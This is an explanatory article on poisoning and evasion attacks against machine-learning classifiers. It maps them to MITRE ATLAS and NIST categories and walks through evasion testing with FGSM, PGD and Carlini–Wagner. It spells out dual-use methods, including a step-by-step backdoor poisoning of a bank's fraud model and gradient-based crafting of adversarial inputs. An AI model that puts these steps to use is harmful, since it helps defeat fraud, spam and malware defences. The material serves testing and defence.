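# Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Machine-Learning Classifiers: the MITRE ATLAS Catalogue, Testing, Defence and Insurance

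## Classifiers, their attackers and the ATLAS catalogue

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of several classes. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, the models banks use to detect card fraud, and face-matching systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Some people try to cause errors in these systems to gain money or access. An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. Data poisoning alters the data a classifier learns from, so that the trained model makes errors. Both belong to the research field called adversarial machine learning.

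MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, keeps ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security teams use it to name the attacks they defend against and to plan tests. Readers need a rough idea of how a classifier produces its outputs to understand the entries.

### Training and use

To build a spam filter, developers collect old messages and label each one "spam" or "harmless". They also turn each message into features, which are numbers the model can calculate with, such as whether a certain word occurs, how many links there are, and how old the sender's domain is. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, so that its predictions fit the labels.

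Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then converts the score z into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The training loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the true labels. The loss is −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. So if the filter gives a message a 95% chance of being spam, the loss is about 0.05 if it was spam and about 3.0 if it wasn't. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all the messages stops falling.

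The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the model gives both classes equal probability, here those with z = 0 and p = 50%. Operators can set the cut-off elsewhere, and for email they often do, because losing a real message is worse than reading an advertisement. Using the trained model on new inputs is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, but many operators regularly retrain the model on new data, which matters a good deal for poisoning.

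Logistic regression is one of the classical models, and its boundary is flat, such as a straight line with two features or a plane with three. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, so only the training examples nearest the gap determine its position. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and developers usually combine hundreds of trees. People mostly choose the features for all these models by hand.

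A deep network learns its own features. It takes something close to the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the bytes of a file, and passes it through many layers, often with millions of weights in all. Nobody can read the decision boundary off those weights, but an attacker who has a copy of the network doesn't need to. The developer uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, and the attacker can use the same calculus to find how it changes with each pixel, and therefore which small alterations do the most damage. Decision trees are more awkward to attack, though far from safe, because their output changes in jumps. With no slope to follow, attackers have to search in other ways.

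### One filter, attacked twice

Suppose a filter looks at a single feature, whether a message contains the word "prize", and learns from 1,000 old messages. Spam made up 190 of the 200 messages with the word and 210 of the 800 without it. Logistic regression with one yes-or-no feature reproduces those shares exactly, so the trained filter gives a message with "prize" a 95% chance of being spam and any other message 26%. The filter's score is z = −1.03 + 3.98x, where x is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. It blocks messages with the word and delivers the rest.

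A spammer can evade the filter by writing "pr1ze". A person still reads "prize", but the filter computes x = 0 and gives the message a score of −1.03, so the message goes through. The filter's two weights are unchanged, so it will still block the next message with the correct spelling.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Suppose the operator uses every click on "not spam" as a label, and an attacker opens enough accounts to add 200 messages containing "prize" to the next training set, all labelled harmless. The word now occurs in 400 training messages, 190 of them spam, so the retrained filter estimates a 47.5% chance that a message containing it is spam. The weight on "prize" drops from 3.98 to 0.93. Ordinary, correctly spelled prize spam from any sender now gets a score of −0.10 and reaches the inbox.

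This crude attack takes up a sixth of the training set and lowers the filter's accuracy on the original 1,000 messages from 78% to 60%, which anyone with a clean test set would notice. A backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker poisons the training data so that a filter with more features treats some odd string of characters as a sign that a message is harmless. Ordinary mail never contains the string, so ordinary tests give much the same results as before. Removing the poisoned data afterwards may not help because, as MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes, the behaviour can persist in the trained model. The operator has to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

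### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Testing a claim that a classifier is "robust" requires a threat model, because every classifier fails against an attacker with enough freedom.

Some attackers want a targeted error, such as getting a particular malware file classified as harmless or a particular face matched to a particular passport. Others want general degradation, making the classifier so unreliable that its owner stops trusting it or spends the week correcting its output by hand. Defenders need different measurements for each. A drop in overall accuracy reveals general degradation, but a targeted attack may not cause a noticeable drop, since one wrong answer in a million barely changes the average.

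An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from black-box access, which reveals only the model's answers to queries, to white-box access, which reveals its internals. The definition of "white-box" has changed over the years, so anyone comparing two test reports should check which definition each uses. ATLAS now reserves the term for complete knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and classes. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (Siva Kumar, Anderson, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), the draft from which ATLAS grew, used it for an attacker who had the architecture, the code or the training data. An attacker with only the training data would therefore count as white-box under the older definition but not under the current one.

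White-box attacks are the most effective, according to MITRE. Black-box attacks need more queries and generally do worse, and the victim may be monitoring the query interface. But attackers can get closer to white-box conditions by training a stand-in model that imitates the target. They use their full knowledge of the stand-in to develop an attack, then try it on the target. If the two models are similar enough, the attack often works on both, so keeping a model secret probably protects it less than its owner hopes. Will Pearce and Nick Landers got past Proofpoint's email protection this way, with a copy they built from scores in email headers. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) also describes model theft as a step towards evasion.

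Access describes which parts of a system the attacker can reach or alter. For models, ATLAS distinguishes access to a query interface, a product that contains the model, the physical surroundings that a sensor observes, and a full copy of the model. Someone who alters the scene in front of a camera needs no login. Access to training data is separate, and a poisoner can get it by breaking into the training pipeline, tampering with a dataset that the developers download, or being a user whose feedback the system learns from.

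A threat model for a fraud classifier might describe a thief who wants stolen-card payments under $200 approved, sees only "approved" or "declined", and can try fifty payments a day. That is specific enough to test. A thief with a friend on the team that labels disputed payments would require a different test.

Attackers also don't always use machine-learning techniques. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that some real attacks used ordinary hacking alone, some used adversarial machine learning alone, and some combined them. In one of their cases, an outsider got in through a misconfigured code repository at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, without using any adversarial machine learning. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, thought the risks of AI were often overstated. He told MITRE's interviewer at the launch of the 2020 matrix that AI typically isn't an adversary's first avenue,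 particularly against critical infrastructure. Evasion is different in one respect, because the classifier may itself be the security barrier, as a malware detector is, and an intruder then has to get past it somehow.

### ATLAS and its parent

Microsoft, MITRE and eleven partners released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. The partners included IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, the universities of Toronto and Cardiff, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and Microsoft sells security products, but the finding explains why the partners wrote the matrix for security analysts who had never thought about attacks on a model.

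For the same reason, they copied the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of cyberattacks, which analysts already knew. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to record how persistent, well-organised intruders behave inside Windows networks, as part of a research project on detecting them after they have broken in. The 2020 matrix kept ATT&CK's vocabulary but changed its meaning slightly. "Persistence", which in ATT&CK means a lasting foothold in a company's network, came to mean a lasting foothold in the machine-learning part of it. By October 2021 the matrix was called ATLAS.

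The catalogue has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as gathering information or stealing data. A technique is a method of achieving that goal, and many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. A mitigation is a countermeasure linked to the techniques it is meant to hinder. A case study describes one real attack or demonstration as a series of steps, each matched to a technique.

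Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in ATLAS version 2026.07 carry a cross-reference to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are found only in ATLAS and cover much of what is specific to attacking classifiers, including getting queries to a model, training a stand-in and preparing the altered input. One technique can serve several tactics. ATLAS lists evasion of a model under initial access, hiding from defences and impact, because the same technique can fool a face matcher at a login screen or a malware detector after a break-in.

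ATLAS has grown quickly. The table draws on MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the data file of version 2026.07.

| | October 2021 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |

Between October 2021 and September 2025 the number of case studies rose from 15 to 33.

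Most of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns language models and agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own through tools such as email or a web browser. The fifteen techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 deal almost entirely with these two areas. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, single out the same areas and report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project that began in 2024. The owner of a classifier, such as a spam filter or fraud model, can skip much of this material. Each technique now has tags for the kind of system it applies to. The entries for evading a model and for crafting adversarial inputs are tagged only "Predictive AI", while the entry for poisoning training data applies to every kind of model.

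Cunningham and Dotter also report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. The newest entries in version 2026.07 are dated 31 July 2026, and later versions may well have followed. Entries change between releases. The May version, summarised in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), had a separate technique for publishing poisoned datasets, which was gone by July. A contract or audit report that cites an ATLAS identifier should therefore also cite the version. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, the parent catalogue, added AI-focused techniques.

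### No odds and no prices

Siva Kumar and colleagues warned users in 2020 that the matrix, a collection of known techniques, was "not a risk prioritization framework". It still doesn't rank techniques by risk, but MITRE now gives each one a maturity grade, which shows whether it has worked in research, in a realistic demonstration or in a real attack. Cunningham and Dotter recommend using the grade to help set priorities. It helps somewhat, but a technique that criminals used once in 2021 can carry the same grade as one they use every day. A technique's record in the data file has fields for its description, dates, platforms and maturity, but none for frequency or loss.

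Counting ATLAS case studies won't show how likely attacks are. The project's early *Case Studies Page* shows that its editors picked cases to cover a variety of attacks, attackers and systems. They asked contributors for attacks that targeted commercial systems in production and that the contributors had permission to publish. Many of the cases were researchers' demonstrations. A company that quietly lost money when an attacker evaded its fraud model had no obvious reason to submit a case. Some case studies do give a loss figure. MITRE (2023), for example, cites losses of more than $77 million from an attack on a tax authority's face-recognition system. Such a figure shows that a large loss is possible, but not how likely another one is.

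The documents from the 2020 launch did repeat one number that looks like a probability, a forecast by the research firm Gartner. In Microsoft's version, 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out the word "AI" and made it 30% of cyberattacks, a much larger claim. Neither document supported the prediction with a count of actual attacks.

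## How to classify a poisoning or evasion attack

Two published schemes help an analyst label an attack on a classifier. ATLAS names the steps an attacker takes, so one incident usually gets several ATLAS labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 100-2 E2025, sorts whole attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows, so the same incident often needs only one label. ATLAS is more useful for incident reports and test plans, while the NIST taxonomy is more useful for working out what kind of failure to look for.

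### The ATLAS entries and their grades

MITRE added the three maturity grades in September 2025. Feasible means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means that it has been shown in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or on a realistic AI system. Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The table lists the main evasion and poisoning entries in version 2026.07. Every identifier also has the prefix "AML.", as in AML.T0015.

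| Identifier and name | Meaning | Tactic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0015 Evade AI Model | Using an altered or fake input to make a model misjudge it | Initial access, defence evasion, impact | Realized |
| T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | Preparing such an input | AI attack staging | Realized |
| T0043.000 White-Box Optimization | Calculating the alteration from a full copy of the target | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
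| T0043.001 Black-Box Optimization | Finding the alteration by querying the target | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
| T0043.002 Black-Box Transfer | Developing the alteration on a stand-in model | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
| T0043.003 Manual Modification | Altering the input by hand, often by trial and error | AI attack staging | Realized |
| T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adding the pattern that sets off a planted backdoor | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
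| T0031 Erode AI Model Integrity | Degrading a model with adversarial inputs until people lose confidence in it | Impact | Realized |
| T0046 Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Causing floods of detections that waste analysts' time | Impact | Feasible |
| T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Manipulating the data, labels or feedback a model learns from | Persistence | Realized |
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Changing a model's weights, directly or through further training | AI attack staging, persistence | Demonstrated |
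| T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Putting a poisoned dataset where developers may download it | Resource development | Demonstrated |
| T0010.002 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Reaching the victim through its data sources or labelling contractors | Initial access | Realized |
| T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity | Spoiling a dataset so that it loses value and its users waste time on repairs | Impact | Demonstrated |

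Older mappings list the publishing of poisoned datasets as T0019. MITRE created T0115.000 for the same activity on 31 July 2026.

### Evasion in ATLAS

ATLAS separates preparing an input from using it. A spammer who tries out misspellings on his own copy of a filter is crafting adversarial data. He evades the model only when he sends the message and the real filter delivers it. The entry on crafting also covers inputs that make a model use as much energy as possible, which may slow a classifier down without causing it to misclassify anything.

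Four of the five sub-techniques are ways of finding an alteration that works. In the fifth, Insert Backdoor Trigger, the attacker already knows which pattern to add because they have poisoned the model to respond to it. An analyst who finds this step in an incident should therefore also look for earlier poisoning.

ATLAS grades Manual Modification as Realized, but both kinds of optimisation and transfer from a stand-in as only Demonstrated. Although the research literature is full of optimisation algorithms, real attackers seem mostly to alter the input by hand until something gets through. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that also suggests this. The study found 100 adversarial examples in a sample of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images,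 with no sign of optimisation.

But that sample leaves out the pages that the detector confidently passed, which would probably include any successful optimised attack. A victim may also have only the altered file to examine, which may not show how the attacker made the change. So the lower grade for optimisation is weak evidence that criminals don't use it. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by grade, so a tester who keeps only the Realized ones will drop white-box optimisation, which MITRE describes as the most effective method.

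Two other entries cover attackers who want to wear out the people who rely on a classifier. Chaff data is meant to make the detector raise too many alarms, which is nearly the opposite of what a malware author wants. Erode AI Model Integrity more broadly covers any adversarial inputs that degrade performance over time. It's a little odd that ATLAS rates chaff only as Feasible, since sending junk data takes little skill.

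### Poisoning in ATLAS

Training Data Poisoning is the central entry, and most of the others describe how the bad data arrives or what else it damages. Suppose an attacker uploads a doctored collection of malware samples to a public repository (T0115.000). When a security company downloads it, the attacker has reached the company through its data supply (T0010.002). The case becomes Training Data Poisoning only when the company trains its detector on the collection. That may happen months after the upload, or never if the company doesn't use the download.

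The supply-chain entry also covers private data. MITRE's example is an attacker who changes labels while an outside service produces them. Erode Dataset Integrity applies when the dataset itself is the target, for instance if its owner sells it or many teams depend on it. Poison AI Model applies when the attacker changes the model by editing its weights or training it further on poisoned data.

ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning only under persistence, so someone who searches the matrix's impact column for techniques that could harm a fraud model will find Erode Dataset Integrity but miss the main poisoning entry.

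Manipulate AI Model (T0018), the parent of Poison AI Model, is graded Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware (hiding malicious code in a model file), has that grade. Poison AI Model is only Demonstrated, so a risk report that quotes the parent's grade overstates the evidence that attackers have tampered with a model's outputs. Training Data Poisoning is Realized, but the entry isn't limited to predictive AI, so the grade doesn't establish that the victim was running a classifier.

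Grades can also be too low. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, which targets people and not classifiers, has a grade of only Feasible in the July file. Yet the entry describes real frauds with significant losses, and its references include one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI first by objective. An availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely, reliable service from the model. An integrity violation makes the model give the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks the training data or the model, and can make evasion easier by giving the attacker a copy of the model to work on.

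The term "availability" may mislead readers who associate it with server outages, because an availability attack can also aim to make a running classifier unreliable. For example, poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks a third of legitimate mail counts as an availability attack, even if the filter still responds instantly.

The taxonomy then classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, which might be the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use or the source code. Some attackers can only send queries. A further category, "label limit", covers attackers who can add or alter training examples but can't choose their labels. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction clean-label poisoning.

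Evasion attacks are classified mainly by how much the attacker knows about the model, from white-box to black-box. Black-box attacks are further divided by whether the model returns confidence scores or only a final label. The NIST report uses the term "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge, who may, for example, know the model's architecture but not its weights, or have data that resembles the training set.

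The NIST report distinguishes four main classes of poisoning. The definitions use f for the trained classifier, D for its training data, x for an input and y for its correct class. Evasion changes x but leaves D and f unchanged. Data poisoning changes D, so training produces a different classifier, f′. The table pairs each class with the closest ATLAS entries. NIST's identifiers begin with "NISTAML".

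| NIST class | Identifier | What the attacker does | Closest ATLAS entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | .022 | Changes x to x′ so that f(x′) ≠ y | T0043.000 or T0043.003, then T0015 |
| Black-box evasion | .025 | Does the same without knowing the internals of f | T0043.001 or T0043.002, then T0015 |
| Availability poisoning | .013 | Changes D so that f′ is wrong on many ordinary inputs | T0020, sometimes T0059 |
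| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Changes D so that f′ is wrong on a few chosen inputs | T0020 |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Changes D so that f′ is wrong when x carries the backdoor trigger | T0020, T0043.004, T0015 |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | Changes the model itself | T0018.000 |

Targeted and backdoor poisoning are easy to confuse because both leave most predictions unchanged. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the target inputs in advance, such as messages from one particular sender, and doesn't need to alter them later. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can target any input to which they can later add the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. They note that an attacker can instead alter the training code, which is a particular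 danger when the owner outsources training.

Model poisoning has three identifiers because it can damage availability, damage integrity, or arrive through a supplier. It is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful one.

All of this applies to other classifiers as well as deep networks. The report dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the list of identifiers begins, so anyone citing the identifiers in a contract should check for a corrected edition.

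### Where the two schemes divide matters differently

ATLAS puts every effect of poisoned training data under one technique, T0020. A filter that has become generally worse and a filter with a hidden backdoor therefore get the same label, although they need different tests. The NIST taxonomy separates them, but its label for backdoor poisoning doesn't record whether the data came from a public download, a labelling contractor or the owner's own customers. The owner needs to know the source to prevent a repeat attack, and ATLAS has entries for some of those routes.

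The NIST report leaves ordinary hacking to other taxonomies, whereas ATLAS includes steps such as opening accounts and stealing passwords. ATLAS also has an entry for manual modification, the only method of crafting inputs that it grades as Realized. The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for manual modification or chaff data.

ATLAS and the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues even define "white-box" differently. NIST's general definition includes knowledge of the training data, which ATLAS doesn't require, and the report classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as gray-box. Someone who extracts a face detector from a phone app therefore has white-box access in ATLAS but mounts a gray-box attack in the NIST scheme. The NIST report isn't entirely consistent on this, because its chapter on evasion mentions only the architecture and parameters. A test report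 should simply list what the tester had access to.

### A fraud model, step by step

Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every week. It labels a payment "fraud" if the customer disputes it and "genuine" if nobody does within a set time. A gang opens accounts under invented names and uses them to pay a shop it owns. The payments look like typical card fraud, but each carries a rare combination of order details, which will serve as the backdoor trigger. Nobody disputes the payments, so they enter the training data falsely labelled "genuine".

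Say the bank trains on 2 million payments, of which the gang contributed 300. Of similar payments without the trigger, 80% turn out to be fraud, but the bank has recorded no fraud among those with it. A model that learns the trigger will treat it as strong evidence that the customer is honest. The gang's payments are 0.015% of the training set, compared with a sixth in the crude attack on the spam filter described earlier, and accuracy on ordinary payments hardly changes. The gang then buys stolen card numbers and adds the trigger to every purchase.

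In ATLAS, the operation is a chain of seven techniques.

| What the gang does | Technique | Tactic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens accounts under invented names | T0021 Establish Accounts | Resource development | Realized |
| Reaches the model through the bank's ordinary payment service | T0047 AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI model access | Realized |
| Makes sham payments with the trigger and leaves them undisputed | T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized |
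| Tries one small payment after the model has been retrained | T0042 Verify Attack | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
| Adds the trigger to stolen-card payments | T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI attack staging | Demonstrated |
| Gets the payments approved | T0015 Evade AI Model | Impact | Realized |
| Keeps the money | T0048.000 Financial Harm | Impact | Realized |

Five of the seven steps are Realized, but the chain as a whole is not, because inserting the trigger, the step that distinguishes it from ordinary fraud, is only Demonstrated. Analysts could also disagree about adding an eighth label, T0018.000 (Poison AI Model). MITRE describes Insert Backdoor Trigger as working in conjunction with Poison AI Model, which would suggest including it. The argument against including it is that the gang never touches the model, since the bank trains it.

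The NIST taxonomy classifies the whole operation as backdoor poisoning, which is an integrity violation by an attacker who controls some of the training data and some later inputs. The gang knows that disputes become training labels, so strictly speaking it has gray-box knowledge.

Small changes to the story affect the two classifications differently:

- If the gang wants approval only for payments from one particular account and uses no trigger, the NIST class becomes targeted poisoning. In ATLAS, the trigger step drops out.
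- If a saboteur disputes thousands of honest payments to make the model useless, it becomes availability poisoning. ATLAS still has T0020, but the trigger and evasion steps go.
- If the bank's investigators set every label themselves, the gang no longer controls the labels and has to mount a clean-label backdoor attack (.021 in the NIST list). The ATLAS chain stays the same.
- If the gang bribes an outside labelling firm, ATLAS adds T0010.002. The NIST class stays the same.

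The chain also helps the bank see where it could interrupt the attack. Real cardholders will eventually dispute the stolen-card payments. Once 600 disputed payments have entered the training data, two-thirds of the payments with the trigger carry the label "fraud", and a bank that declines anything above 50% will start blocking them again. The gang therefore has to make its money before then, and the bank's exposure depends heavily on how long the disputes take to reach the training data.

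### Labels that need a second look

Evade AI Model covers two different kinds of input. One is a genuine input with an alteration, such as a photograph with small changes to its pixels, which a person would still classify correctly. The other is a deepfake, a synthetic face or voice that may well fool a person too. Robust accuracy within a perturbation budget doesn't measure resistance to deepfakes, because a deepfake isn't a small change to a genuine input. A bank could buy a face-matching system with excellent results on such a test and still admit an impostor who uses a synthetic video. The NIST report also groups different attacks under evasion. It describes adversarial examples as similar to the original input, but its real-world cases of evasion include deepfakes, masks and wigs.

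The simplest remedy is to record T0015 together with the method used, either a sub-technique of T0043 or Generate Deepfakes (T0088). This also makes the grades more informative, because T0015 as a whole and Generate Deepfakes are both graded Realized, while White-Box Optimization is only Demonstrated.

One incident can carry many labels, so adding up labels overcounts attacks. The fraud example would add seven to the total. Some labels also describe steps that nobody took. In ATLAS case study AML.CS0058, researchers from Skyld extracted model files from the Google Photos app. MITRE gives the case seven labels, including White-Box Optimization and Evade AI Model, but describes those two steps only as attacks that the recovered models "could" make possible. A search for evasion cases will still return it. An organisation that keeps its own incident register can avoid this problem by marking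 each step as completed, attempted or possible.

Older records have a further problem because MITRE renamed and redefined T0020 in July 2026. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* preserves the former name and wording. The old definition covered changes to data or labels that planted a weakness for a backdoor trigger to activate later. It described poison introduced through the supply chain or after the attacker gained access to the system. The new definition adds removing data and manipulating feedback and data collection, and it expressly includes targeted errors and general loss of performance.

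The change matters for cases like the fraud gang's, which fits the new definition well but fitted the old one badly because the gang didn't break into the bank or compromise a supplier. AICSR's summary of the May version and the supply-chain data entry in MITRE's own July file still use the old name, so a search of past reports should include both names. Replacing the old name in an incident register won't be enough, since analysts who followed the old definition may have left out cases of manipulated feedback.

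## How to test a classifier against evasion

In an evasion test, the tester plays the attacker. They take inputs that the classifier gets right, alter them within agreed limits, and count how many it then gets wrong. A low count can mean that the classifier is robust or that the tester did a poor job of searching for alterations that fool it. Researchers have repeatedly judged classifiers to be robust when the search was poor.

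### Evasion as a search problem

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here L is the loss, x the original input, y its correct class and δ the change. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. If the loss gets high enough, the classifier predicts the wrong class, and x + δ is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead, which is equivalent when there are only two classes.

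For images, S usually contains every change up to some maximum size, called the perturbation budget and written ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ways to measure size. The table applies them to two alterations of a grey image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Distance | What it measures | 100 pixels changed by 0.1 each | One pixel changed from black to white |
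|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 100 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The two alterations are equally large under L2 but very different under the other two distances, so a budget is meaningless unless the report names the distance used. Carlini and Wagner didn't say which distance is best, and they warned that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

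*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the conventional L∞ budgets as 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These budgets make papers comparable, but they don't describe what any real attacker can do. Results can also change quickly with the budget. One image network tested in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly at 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. A supplier could make that network look moderately robust by reporting only the result at 3/255, so buyers should ask for a curve showing accuracy over several budgets.

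### Why many tiny changes add up

A change too small to see can reverse a classifier's confident prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that this can happen because the effects of many tiny changes to the input add up.

Take a linear classifier like the logistic regression described earlier. Suppose it has 1,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.01, and it flags a file as malware when its score is above 0. A certain malware file gets a score of 0.8. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, and changing one feature by that much moves the score by only 0.001 on average. But the attacker can lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

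1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

The score drops from 0.8 to −0.2, which lowers the model's estimated probability of malware from 69% to 45%, and the file passes. With ten features of the same average weight, the attacker could have moved the score by only 0.01.

In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of features. The shift therefore grows with the number of features unless the weights shrink in proportion. A colour photograph 299 pixels square has 268,203 numbers for an attacker to adjust. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a well-known image network, by changing only the last binary digit of each number.

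Random noise of the same size does much less damage, because about half the changes raise the score and the rest lower it. If all the weights in the example were exactly 0.01 in size, adding or subtracting 0.1 at random would typically move the score by about 0.03. So a classifier can classify blurry photographs and bad scans correctly and still have no resistance to an attacker. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. Their attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without the noise.

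A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read the digits after such large changes because nearly all the original pixels are black or white.

### Three attacks with full access

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this trick to any model whose slopes the tester can calculate:

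x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is a list of slopes, one for each feature, showing how the loss changes as that feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The tester runs the input through the model, calculates the slopes, moves every feature by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss, and checks the new prediction. No attack within the same L∞ budget can do better against a linear classifier. The malware example above is an instance of this attack.

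The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input in one big step, which can miss in a deep network because the slopes change as the input moves. FGSM is still useful as a quick first check, since a successful attack shows that the classifier has a problem, but the tester learns almost nothing from a failed one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

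xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Calculate the slopes there and move each feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Apply Π, which brings any feature that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step took it to 0.63, Π puts it back to 0.60.
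4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 100 times.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

PGD is restarted from different points because a single run can stop at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they couldn't rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that gradients don't lead to. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are useful for guiding an attack, a condition many defences have failed to meet.

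PGD fixes the budget and asks whether the classifier fails. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes it fail. Its L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 size of the change, and g measures how far the model is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants:

g(x′) = max(highest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ)

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities, and t is the target class. Suppose a malware file has raw scores of 5.0 for "malware" and 2.0 for "harmless", and the attacker wants it classified as "harmless". g starts at 3.0, the difference between the two scores, and reaches zero when they are equal. With κ at 2, the search continues until "harmless" is ahead by two points. This margin makes the example more likely to work on other models.

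The attack has three more parts:

- A pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over v, which can be any number.
- The constant c sets how much a wrong answer is worth compared with a small change. If c is too low the prediction never flips, and if it's too high the attack makes a needlessly large change. They find a good value by 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each round.
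- Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the result has to be rounded, which can undo a very delicate attack. If it does, they adjust single pixels until the attack works again.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of g, and the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which earlier researchers had mostly used. They also attacked defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the smoothed probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of older attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of the images. Anyone who had tested the defence with the older methods would have approved a classifier with practically no protection.

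### Flaws in the model or patterns in the data?

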